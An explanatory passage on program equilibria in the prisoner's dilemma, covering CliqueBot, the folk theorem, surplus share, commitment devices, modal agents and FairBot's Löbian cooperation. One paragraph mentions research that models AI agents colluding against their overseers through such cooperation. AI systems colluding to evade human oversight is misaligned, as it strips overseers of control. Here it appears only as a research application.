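# How efficient is cooperation between programs that read each other's code in the prisoner's dilemma?

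## What is a program game, and how is lost welfare measured?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then outputs a move. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly using the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two self-interested players both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the program game, mutual cooperation can be stable, because some programs cooperate with each other and neither player would do better by submitting a different one.

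But mutual defection is also stable, and so are many outcomes between it and mutual cooperation. Some programs designed to cooperate also fall slightly short of full cooperation because they allow for error or for uncertainty about the other side. The efficiency of cooperation therefore depends on which programs the players submit, and quantifying it requires fixed payoffs and a measure of what the players lose.

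In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count not only software as programs but also AI model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions, so long as each side can inspect the inner workings of the other's. Like earlier authors, they call the field open-source game theory.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each decide once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), and all the losses that follow are in the same units. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

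| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives player 1 one more point whatever player 2 does, which means that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for player 2, so the two players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

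A story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) fits these numbers. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each prefers the other's colour. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If each cap is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person, they have 1 each if both keep their caps and 3 each if both give. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 4. Cooperating (giving) therefore lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does.

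### From moves to programs

A promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does may not be enough to escape the dilemma, because it may not determine what happens. If both players make this promise, they can keep it by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one player resolves to match the other and the other resolves to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies them both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a problem of trust, since a player may have no reason to carry out an announced intention when ignoring it would bring a higher payoff.

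A program game removes both problems. The condition in a program refers to a text, which exists before anybody moves, and the code that the opponent reads is the code that makes the move. If player 1 submits program p₁ and player 2 submits p₂, the computer runs p₁ on the text of p₂ and p₂ on the text of p₁. The two outputs are the moves, and the players receive the payoffs from the table. Programs may also choose at random, in which case payoffs are evaluated by their expected values.

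A program that analyses another program could run forever, but the game must still produce a payoff. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids this problem by limiting the players to a simple language without loops. *Computability Constraints in Games* (Rubinstein, 1998) instead gives each player a default move that applies whenever the program fails to produce a legitimate one. The simple examples below don't depend on which approach is used.

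Many of the programs also need to refer to themselves. Oesterheld gives each program direct access to its own code, but adds that the results do not depend on this, since a program can reproduce its own text. Rubinstein shows how with a program of four commands. The first command writes the text of the other three into working memory. The program then checks that the opponent's last three commands match this text and that the opponent's first command is an instruction to write it. If both checks succeed, the opponent is an exact copy. The program recognises the copy without containing a complete description of itself, which would be impossible because a program's full description is always longer than any text written inside it.

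A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. If U₁(p₁, p₂) is player 1's payoff when the two programs run against each other, then U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(p, p₂) for every program p that player 1 could have submitted, and the corresponding condition holds for player 2. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are programs. Unlike in the ordinary game, player 1's switch to a new program can change player 2's move, because player 2's unchanged program reads the new one. A player who deviates towards defection can therefore lose the other side's cooperation in the same round.

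### CliqueBot

The two simplest programs ignore their input: CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. All three names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). The table gives the payoffs when players choose among these three programs.

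| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits a program with any other text, player 2's CliqueBot defects, whatever that program does. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Deviating therefore lowers a player's payoff by at least 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also safe in the sense that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates as well.

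DefectBot against DefectBot is also an equilibrium, since no program a player submits will make DefectBot cooperate. But defection is no longer dominant, because the best reply to CliqueBot is another CliqueBot. Among these three programs, CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot against every opponent. This is not true in the full program game, where DefectBot gets 4 and CliqueBot gets 1 against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot.

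CliqueBot's weakness is that it requires an exact match. Suppose both players choose CliqueBot, but player 2's file has an extra space at the end of a line. The space doesn't change the program's instructions, but it makes the two files different, so both programs defect. Each player gets 1 instead of 3, and the total falls from 6 to 2.

This mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 points by submitting an exact copy of the other's file, extra space included. But the players choose their programs without seeing each other's, and if both made that correction at once, they would just swap files and defect again. So they need a way to settle on one text. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) calls the cooperative equilibrium fragile and unlikely to come about in practice. Barasz and colleagues point out that a population of such programs would resemble an "all-out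 war between incompatible cliques". A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to write the list beforehand and make sure that every program on it cooperates in return. Later designs respond to the opponent's behaviour rather than its exact text. FairBot, for example, looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

### Where the idea comes from

Several authors arrived at the same program. Oesterheld credits Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), with first showing that it allows mutual cooperation. Also in the 1980s, Ken Binmore considered players modelled as computing machines that exchange their codes before play, but Barasz and colleagues note that he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. In 1998, Rubinstein discussed the self-recognising machine and defined a game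 in which the players choose machines.

Tennenholtz named and formalised the program equilibrium in 2004. He based it on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His example has two programmers, each deciding whether to open their private disk space to public use. He also worked out the full set of payoffs that program equilibria can produce in any game, not just the prisoner's dilemma. Authors differ on who deserves credit for the concept. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) attribute it to Howard and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz.

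### The surplus share

Mutual defection gives the two players a total of 2, and full cooperation, in which both cooperate with certainty, gives them a total of 6. The difference of 4 is the surplus that cooperation can create. The surplus share is the part of it that the players actually obtain:

surplus share = (total payoff − 2) / 4

The surplus share is 0 at mutual defection and 1 at full cooperation. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the total payoff is 4 and the surplus share is one half. The two CliqueBots have a surplus share of 1, which drops to 0 with the stray space.

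Programs that act at random need a slightly more general calculation. Let player 1 cooperate with probability q₁ and player 2 with probability q₂, independently of each other. Weighting each cell of the payoff table by its probability, player 1 expects

3q₁q₂ + 0·q₁(1 − q₂) + 4(1 − q₁)q₂ + 1·(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

When one multiplies this out, the terms in q₁q₂ cancel, because 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. What remains is

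- player 1's payoff: 1 + 3q₂ − q₁
- player 2's payoff: 1 + 3q₁ − q₂
- total: 2 + 2(q₁ + q₂).

Putting the total into the definition gives a surplus share of (q₁ + q₂)/2, which is simply the average of the two cooperation probabilities.

For example, suppose player 1 cooperates with probability 0.9 and player 2 with probability 0.6. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 1.8 − 0.9 = 1.9 and player 2's is 1 + 2.7 − 0.6 = 3.1, so the player who cooperates less earns more. The total is 5 and the surplus share is 0.75. If player 2 lowers q₂ by 0.01, player 2 gains 0.01, player 1 loses 0.03, and the surplus share falls by half a percentage point.

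The formulas hold even if the moves are not independent. Each player starts from 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other cooperates, which gives the payoffs in all four cells. The expected payoffs therefore depend only on each player's overall probability of cooperating, not on whether the players tend to cooperate together. This is useful for programs that read each other, since their moves will often be correlated.

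The surplus share equals the average probability of cooperation in this game because the payoffs 3 and 1 have the same sum as 4 and 0, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives for exchanges like that of the two caps. This rule can fail in other prisoner's dilemmas, such as one where defecting against a cooperator pays 5 instead of 4 and the other payoffs are unchanged. If both players then cooperate independently with probability one half, the expected total is 4.5 and the surplus share is 0.625. If they instead always make the same move, cooperating half the time, the surplus share is 0.5.

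The surplus share also covers only the two players. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them, and in that application a high surplus share would be bad for the overseers.

### Equilibrium, Pareto-optimality and total payoff

An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Even very simple programs can produce an outcome that has some but not all of three properties: Pareto optimality, stability and a high total payoff.

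| Programs submitted | Payoffs | Program equilibrium? | Pareto-optimal? | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot, CliqueBot | 3, 3 | yes | yes | 1 |
| CooperateBot, CooperateBot | 3, 3 | no | yes | 1 |
| CooperateBot, DefectBot | 0, 4 | no | yes | 0.5 |
| DefectBot, DefectBot | 1, 1 | yes | no | 0 |
| CliqueBot, CliqueBot with an extra space | 1, 1 | no | no | 0 |

Whether a result is an equilibrium depends on the programs as well as the moves they make. Two CooperateBots get the same payoffs as two CliqueBots, but the CooperateBots are not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and collect 4.

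Pareto-optimality is a fairly weak requirement in this game. If both players cooperate with probability below 1, raising both probabilities by the same small amount helps both players, so the outcome is not Pareto-optimal. If one player is already certain to cooperate, no change can help one player without hurting the other. The Pareto-optimal outcomes are therefore those in which at least one player is certain to cooperate, and their surplus share can be anything from one half to 1. For example, the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a total payoff of 5, as do probabilities of 1 and 0.5. The first outcome is not Pareto-optimal, since moving to 1 and 0.7 would give each player another 0.2. The second is Pareto-optimal, with payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5, but still wastes a quarter of the surplus. By Tennenholtz's general result, a suitable pair of programs can make this second outcome an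 equilibrium.

Full cooperation also need not be Pareto-optimal in every prisoner's dilemma. If defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 7, two players who each independently cooperated with probability 5/6 would expect about 3.08 each, slightly more than the 3 they get from full cooperation. When that payoff is 4, full cooperation is Pareto-optimal and gives the highest total payoff.

Measuring welfare by the surplus share also assumes that a point is worth the same to both players, because it adds their payoffs together. The other two tests don't require this assumption. If all of player 2's payoffs are multiplied by ten, neither player's preferences change, so the equilibria and the Pareto-optimal outcomes stay the same. But the highest total now comes from player 1 cooperating while player 2 defects, which gives 40 points, compared with 33 for full cooperation.

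## Which outcomes can a program equilibrium reach?

Two CliqueBots both cooperate, two DefectBots both defect, and both pairs are program equilibria. The folk theorem for program games identifies every pair of payoffs that a program equilibrium can produce. These are the pairs that two players could produce by choosing their moves independently and that give each player at least as much as that player could secure alone. Rubinstein gave a version of this result in 1998, and Tennenholtz proved it in 2004 for games with any number of players.

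The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where game theorists knew a similar result long before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players can keep each other cooperating by threatening to defect in later rounds. Programs can carry out the same kind of threat within a single round.

### The theorem and its proof

Payoffs have to be feasible, meaning that some way of playing the game produces them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) distinguishes payoffs feasible without correlation, which players can produce by randomising separately, from payoffs feasible with correlation, which may require both moves to depend on the same coin flip. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs feasible without correlation.

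Payoffs also have to be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In a two-player game, it is also the most a player can guarantee without knowing anything about the opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, player 1's expected payoff is 1 + 3q₂ − q₁, where q₁ and q₂ are the players' probabilities of cooperating. Player 2 minimizes this by defecting, and player 1's best response is to defect too, so each player's minimax payoff is 1.

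No equilibrium can give a player less than 1. A player getting less would submit DefectBot instead, which gets 1 + 3q₂, and so at least 1, against any program.

To show that all the remaining payoffs are reachable, Tennenholtz constructs a program for each of them. The players settle on a target, which is a probability of cooperating for each of them, and both submit the same text. With two players, the text amounts to this:

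- If the other program's text differs from this one, hold the other player to their minimax payoff.
- If the texts are the same and this program is playing for player 1, play player 1's part of the target.
- If the texts are the same and this program is playing for player 2, play player 2's part.

Tennenholtz's programming language has a keyword for the player a program represents, so two identical programs can make different moves. With more than two players, the program contains a separate punishment for each player who might deviate.

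For example, suppose the target is that player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. If both players submit the text, player 1 expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 3.5. If either player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, despite the unequal payoffs. CliqueBot is the special case in which the target is full cooperation.

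### The reachable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so player 1's payoff is at least 1 when 3q₂ ≥ q₁, and player 2's is at least 1 when 3q₁ ≥ q₂. A pair of probabilities is therefore reachable if neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other.

| q₁ | q₂ | Payoffs | Surplus share | Reachable? |
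|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5, 3.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1, 3.67 | 0.67 | yes, but only just |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.75, 3.75 | 0.63 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 4 | 0.5 | no |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2, 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 1.4, 1.4 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

The possible pairs of probabilities form a square, and each of the two conditions rules out a triangle along one side that covers one sixth of the square. The remaining two thirds of pairs are equilibrium outcomes. Their payoffs fill a kite-shaped region with corners at (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3). In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium has payoffs (1, 1).

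An outcome is Pareto-optimal when at least one player is certain to cooperate. Such outcomes are equilibria only along two edges of the kite, which run from (11/3, 1) through (3, 3) to (1, 11/3). The surplus share along these edges is 1 at full cooperation and falls to 2/3 at either end, so players who reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium lose at most a third of the surplus. Among all Pareto-optimal outcomes, the share can be as low as one half, when one player is certain to defect and the other is certain to cooperate.

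The lopsided outcomes also hurt one player more than they help the other. Moving from full cooperation to (1, 11/3) raises player 2's payoff by 2/3 of a point and lowers player 1's by two points.

At the end points, the disadvantaged player expects the same payoff from deviating as from complying, so a small error can break the equilibrium. Tennenholtz notes that a computer can store a probability only to a limited precision. With eight binary digits, the nearest values to 1/3 are 85/256 and 86/256. If player 2 cooperates with probability 86/256, player 1 expects slightly more than 1 and has no reason to deviate, but at 85/256 player 1 expects slightly less than 1 and would switch to DefectBot.

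### Why the theorem doesn't select an outcome

The theorem allows any share of the surplus from 0 to 1 and gives no reason to expect one share over another. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is a pair of programs that each cooperate one time in five, which loses 80% of the surplus.

These bad equilibria are stable because the construction punishes a more generous program as harshly as a greedier one. Suppose the players' shared text has a target of one fifth each, and player 1 submits CooperateBot instead, hoping to improve the outcome. Player 2's program detects that the texts differ and defects, so player 1's payoff falls from 1.4 to 0. Both players would prefer a shared text with a higher target, but neither can switch to one alone.

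Two players can both aim for a Pareto-optimal equilibrium and still gain none of the surplus. Suppose player 1 submits the text whose target favours player 1, and player 2 submits CliqueBot. Each program would form a Pareto-optimal equilibrium with a copy of itself, but because the two texts differ, both programs defect and the surplus share is 0. Either player would do better by copying the other's text, even on poor terms, since a payoff of 1.5 is better than the 1 from mutual defection, but neither can see the text to copy.

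*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) compares this problem to the sale of a house. The estate agent has a large, perhaps infinite, stack of contracts. The buyer and the seller can each sign any of them, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening if the two cannot communicate. It becomes fairly likely if they can talk first, even without making binding promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation is an obvious thing to agree on, because it has the highest total payoff and is the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium outcome that treats the players equally. However, these reasons come from outside the theorem. Some later programs try to bargain over the target themselves.

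### Commitment devices and shared coin flips

Tennenholtz's players can only randomise independently. Kalai and colleagues remove this restriction with a more general model, in which each player chooses a commitment device, meaning anything that picks a move for its owner in response to the other player's device. Programs, contracts, lawyers and newspaper advertisements can all be commitment devices.

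Kalai and colleagues require each device to respond to the other device, not to its eventual move, because conditional promises could otherwise contradict each other. For example, if two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, they can't both keep the promise. If each shop instead undercuts the price printed in the other's advertisement by $50, both charge $450.

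Kalai and colleagues also require the devices to be voluntary. A player can always ignore them and choose a move directly, and the other player's device can't react to which move the player chooses. In their example, a divorcing couple play a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer or go without. Tough lawyers always defect, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, a spouse with a flexible lawyer gets 3 against another flexible lawyer, 4 against an unrepresented spouse who cooperates, and 1 against a tough lawyer or an unrepresented spouse who defects. No other choice does better in any of these cases, so both spouses can hire flexible lawyers and cooperate.

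The model goes beyond Tennenholtz's theorem in games where the best outcome requires the players to do different things. Kalai and colleagues use a game in which each of two players either fights or relinquishes:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better whatever the other player does, and each player can guarantee 2 by fighting. Because they play only once, the players can both average more than 2 only if chance decides who gets the 10. Tossing a fair coin for it would give them 5 each on average. If they instead randomise separately, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If both fight with the same probability, the best probability is 5/8, which gives them 3⅛ each on average. Kalai and colleagues report the same figure as the limit of Tennenholtz's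 theorem in a close variant of the game.

The players can run the lottery themselves, without a third party. In the construction of Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a device with three parts: a description of the lottery the player wants, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two lotteries are the same, the devices add the random numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to settle the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. If the agreed lottery has player 1 fight and player 2 relinquish on any result below 0.5, that is the outcome. If the two lotteries differ, each player makes their fallback move, chosen to hold the other player to the minimax payoff.

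Neither player can change the odds of this lottery alone. If player 2's number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the result is too, whatever number player 1 submits. A player who asks for a different lottery triggers the fallback moves and gets at most 2 on average. Kalai and colleagues conclude that players using commitment devices can reach every individually rational payoff that is feasible with correlation.

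Each player's number has to stay hidden from the other until both have committed. Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes, or a cryptographic version in which each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Only the player who built the number can tell which, and can later prove it by revealing the factors.

Some punishments also work only if the other player can't predict them. In the variant that Kalai and colleagues study, there are two styles of fighting, and a player who wants to punish the other must choose between the styles unpredictably. If the punisher chooses before submitting a device, the other device might read the choice and respond to it. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding devices that can react in this way. Tennenholtz's programs avoid it by randomising while they run, so their texts reveal only the probabilities.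 The problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because the punishment is simply to defect.

Shared coin flips also add no points to the map for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, because expected payoffs in that game depend only on how often each player cooperates. Kalai and colleagues do prove one result that applies to this game. No finite set of voluntary devices can reach every point of the kite exactly, because a finite set is enough only if the reachable payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. But for any whole number n, finitely many devices are enough if the players settle for probabilities that are multiples of 1/n.

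The folk theorem also holds without Tennenholtz's ban on loops. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, players can write programs in a general computational model, and their payoffs shrink as the programs take longer to run. The folk theorem there includes payoffs that require correlation. The minimum for each player is the pure minimax payoff, the lowest an opponent can enforce without randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma this is again 1.

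### When taking turns beats mutual cooperation

Some prisoner's dilemmas resemble the fighting game more than the exchange of caps. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets t and the cooperator gets 0. Defection dominates when t is above 2, but when t is above 4, the players' total payoff is also higher if one exploits the other than if both cooperate.

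If both players cooperate independently with probability p, each expects

2p² + t·p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + (t − 2)p − (t − 3)p².

For t of at least 4, this is highest at p = (t − 2)/(2(t − 3)). The table compares the result with mutual cooperation and with a fair coin flip that decides who exploits whom.

| Payoff t | Each player's payoff if both cooperate | Best payoff with equal, independent mixing | Payoff with a coin flip |
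|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 (p = 1) | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 (p = 2/3) | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 23/7 ≈ 3.29 (p = 4/7) | 5 |

When t is 10, full cooperation gives a total of 4 and the coin flip gives 10. The surplus share is then 1 for full cooperation and 4 for the coin flip. Full cooperation is a poor benchmark in such a game, because programs that always achieve it miss most of the possible gain.

Programs that compare texts can reach the coin-flip payoff by the method of Kalai and colleagues. Each player writes a random digit, 0 or 1, into an otherwise agreed text. If the digits match, player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. If they differ, the roles are reversed. If the texts differ anywhere else, both programs defect. Each player's expected payoff is 5, and neither can gain by deviating, because changing one's own digit leaves the odds the same and changing anything else brings at most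 1.

Like CliqueBot, this solution would fail if the code contained an extra space. Alex Mennen investigated whether programs that respond to behaviour instead of text could do as well, using the game in which t is 10. He worked with modal agents, which choose their moves according to what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues developed these agents for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two examples are FairBot and PrudentBot. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The setting is highly idealised. According to the introductory article *modal combat*, the agents have access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any computation will finish.

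Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium in Mennen's game and get 2 each, but the outcome is no longer Pareto-optimal. If both players instead tossed separate coins to choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot, each would get 3.25 on average.

Mennen found that players can do better by randomising over programs that respond to one another. He constructed two modal agents for player 1, X₁ and X₂, and two for player 2, Y₁ and Y₂, with these payoffs:

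| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **X₂** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

If each player tosses a coin to choose between their two agents, every combination of agents leads to exactly one player exploiting the other, and each player's expected payoff is 5. The players never communicate. Their agents coordinate by reasoning about each other, so the choice of agent replaces the random digit.

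Mennen also proved that players can coordinate this way in every game. By choosing modal agents independently, they can reproduce any joint probabilities that a shared lottery could give to the outcomes. In his proof, player 1 draws an outcome and picks an agent that encodes it in what the agent would do if its proof system were inconsistent. That case doesn't arise in actual play, but the other players' agents can reason about it to work out which moves they are supposed to make.

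These results show what the players could achieve if they all followed the plan, but the plan may not be stable. In the example above, it isn't. Both X₁ and X₂ cooperate with DefectBot, so player 2 could submit DefectBot and collect 10 every time.

### Why the coin flip needs programs of unbounded depth

Mennen repaired the example by replacing each of the four agents with an infinite series of increasingly strict versions, numbered from level 0. A level-0 agent behaves much like the original. A higher-level agent lets an opponent exploit it only if it can verify that the opponent would let itself be exploited by the other type of agent at every lower level. For example, Y₂ at level 3 gives in only to opponents that give in to Y₁ at levels 0, 1 and 2.

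Each player tosses a coin to choose between their two types and then picks level n with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. If both players do this, exactly one still exploits the other, and each expects a payoff of 5. Player 2 no longer gains by submitting DefectBot, because only level-0 agents cooperate with it, and player 1 uses one of those with probability 0.1. Player 2 would then expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

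More careful deviations don't increase player 1's payoff either. Suppose player 1 finds a new program that exploits agents of type Y₂ up to level n, but none above that level and none of type Y₁. The following table gives the program's highest possible payoff.

| Player 2's agent | Probability | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Y₂, up to level n | ½(1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹) | at most 10 |
| Y₂, above level n | ½ × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ | at most 2 |
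| Y₁, below level n | ½(1 − 0.9ⁿ) | 0 |
| Y₁, level n and above | ½ × 0.9ⁿ | at most 1 |

The expected payoff is at most 5 − 3.1 × 0.9ⁿ, which is always below 5. The third row prevents the new program from doing better, because to exploit Y₂ at level n, it has to let Y₁ exploit it at every lower level.

Each modal agent has a rank, which measures how deeply it can test its opponent. An agent of rank 0 considers only how the opponent behaves towards the agent itself. An agent of higher rank can also consider how the opponent would behave towards particular agents of lower rank, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Mennen proved that no equilibrium gives either player more than 2 unless the players use agents of unboundedly high rank with some probability.

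He proved it by contradiction. Suppose player 1 expects more than 2, and consider the highest-ranked agent that player 1 uses. It can only earn more than 2 on average by sometimes exploiting one of player 2's agents. Player 2 could then replace the exploited agent with one that recognises player 1's top agent and defects against it, but otherwise behaves almost as before. Player 2 would gain, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. A higher-ranked agent could deter this replacement by testing whether player 2's agent gives in to the agent below and withdrawing cooperation if it doesn't. Every agent that exploits player 2 needs this protection, but player 1's highest-ranked agent has no agent above it to provide it.

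The text-matching program avoids this requirement because it punishes every change to the opponent's text, whether or not the change affects behaviour. It can do this with two numbers and one comparison. Mennen's agents would recognise a cooperative opponent even if it were written differently, but in this game they need an infinite series of programs to get the same 5 points.

The modal agents described so far choose their moves without randomising, and Mennen showed that this restriction can be an even bigger problem in other games. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the choices match and player 2 wins otherwise. When the players submit modal agents, the game has no equilibrium. For any finite list of agents, another agent beats every one of them. However a player randomises over agents, some finite list accounts for nearly all of the probability,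 so the opponent can win almost every time.

An equilibrium exists again if the agents can randomise while running. Each player can submit an agent that chooses heads or tails with equal probability, so reading its code doesn't help the opponent predict its choice. Mennen proved that every game has an equilibrium once agents can do this. In the dilemma with t equal to 10, randomising agents can also sustain an expected payoff of 23/7 each by cooperating with probability 4/7 when they can prove that the opponent does the same.

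But they can't reach 5 each with bounded rank. Every Pareto-optimal outcome in that game totals 10, which requires one player to exploit the other with certainty. An agent that sometimes randomises its own move will sometimes break this pattern, and agents that never randomise face the earlier limit of 2. Mennen left open whether every game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium between randomising modal agents of unbounded rank.

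## How do programs that demand a proof reach full cooperation?

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Unlike CliqueBot, it can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. The idea comes from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, which Barasz and colleagues developed in 2014. Other authors call the same program DUPOC or DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

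FairBot finds a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates with it. No correct proof shows that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, but this case is harder to explain and relies on a theorem in mathematical logic. Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Neither has an instruction to go first, so it may seem that both searches must fail and both programs must defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do, and about 95% predicted defection.

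### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof is a list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. FairBot uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs because a number can encode a program's text and a calculation can represent its run. "FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot" then becomes a statement about numbers, which PA may be able to prove.

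One can also encode proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. Logicians write □P for the statement that PA contains a proof of P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns against confusing □P with the claim that PA proves P. We make that claim about PA from outside it, whereas □P is a statement in PA's own language and can be a line in a PA proof.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, connects the two. If the arrow means "implies", the theorem is:

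If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can also prove outright, even though □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

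A proof that two FairBots will cooperate makes them cooperate. This follows from their code and doesn't depend on any general trust in PA.

### The derivation

Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Barasz and colleagues derive both statements as follows:

1. PA proves □B → A, because FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does.
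2. PA proves □A → B, because FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining these lines, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3.

The derivation doesn't assume that the two programs have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, which CliqueBots can't do. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that even the two inventors of CliqueBot expressed it differently. Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula in the theory of computation, so their programs would defect against each other.

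Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms, as long as they share a strong enough core. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot has an axiom that PA is consistent and the other has an axiom that PA is inconsistent, and they still cooperate.

The derivation relies on Löb's theorem without showing how the circle gets started. The proof of the theorem does show this. Critch and colleagues outline it for two of these programs, and with P as the statement that both cooperate, it works like this:

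1. Construct a statement Ψ that means "if Ψ is provable, then P". PA can express this by the same kind of self-reference that lets a program reproduce its own text.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and combining this with the meaning of Ψ gives a proof of P. So □Ψ → □P.
3. A proof of P makes both FairBots cooperate, so □P → P. It follows that □Ψ → P.
4. But □Ψ → P is exactly what Ψ means, so PA has now proved Ψ.
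5. Since Ψ has a proof, PA can prove □Ψ, and □Ψ → P then gives P.

Neither program has to go first, because the argument replaces the endless chain of predictions with a single self-referential statement. It uses the programs' code only to show that a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation. Payor's lemma, which is related to Löb's theorem but has weaker assumptions, can also be used to prove this result.

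### Why neither player gains by switching

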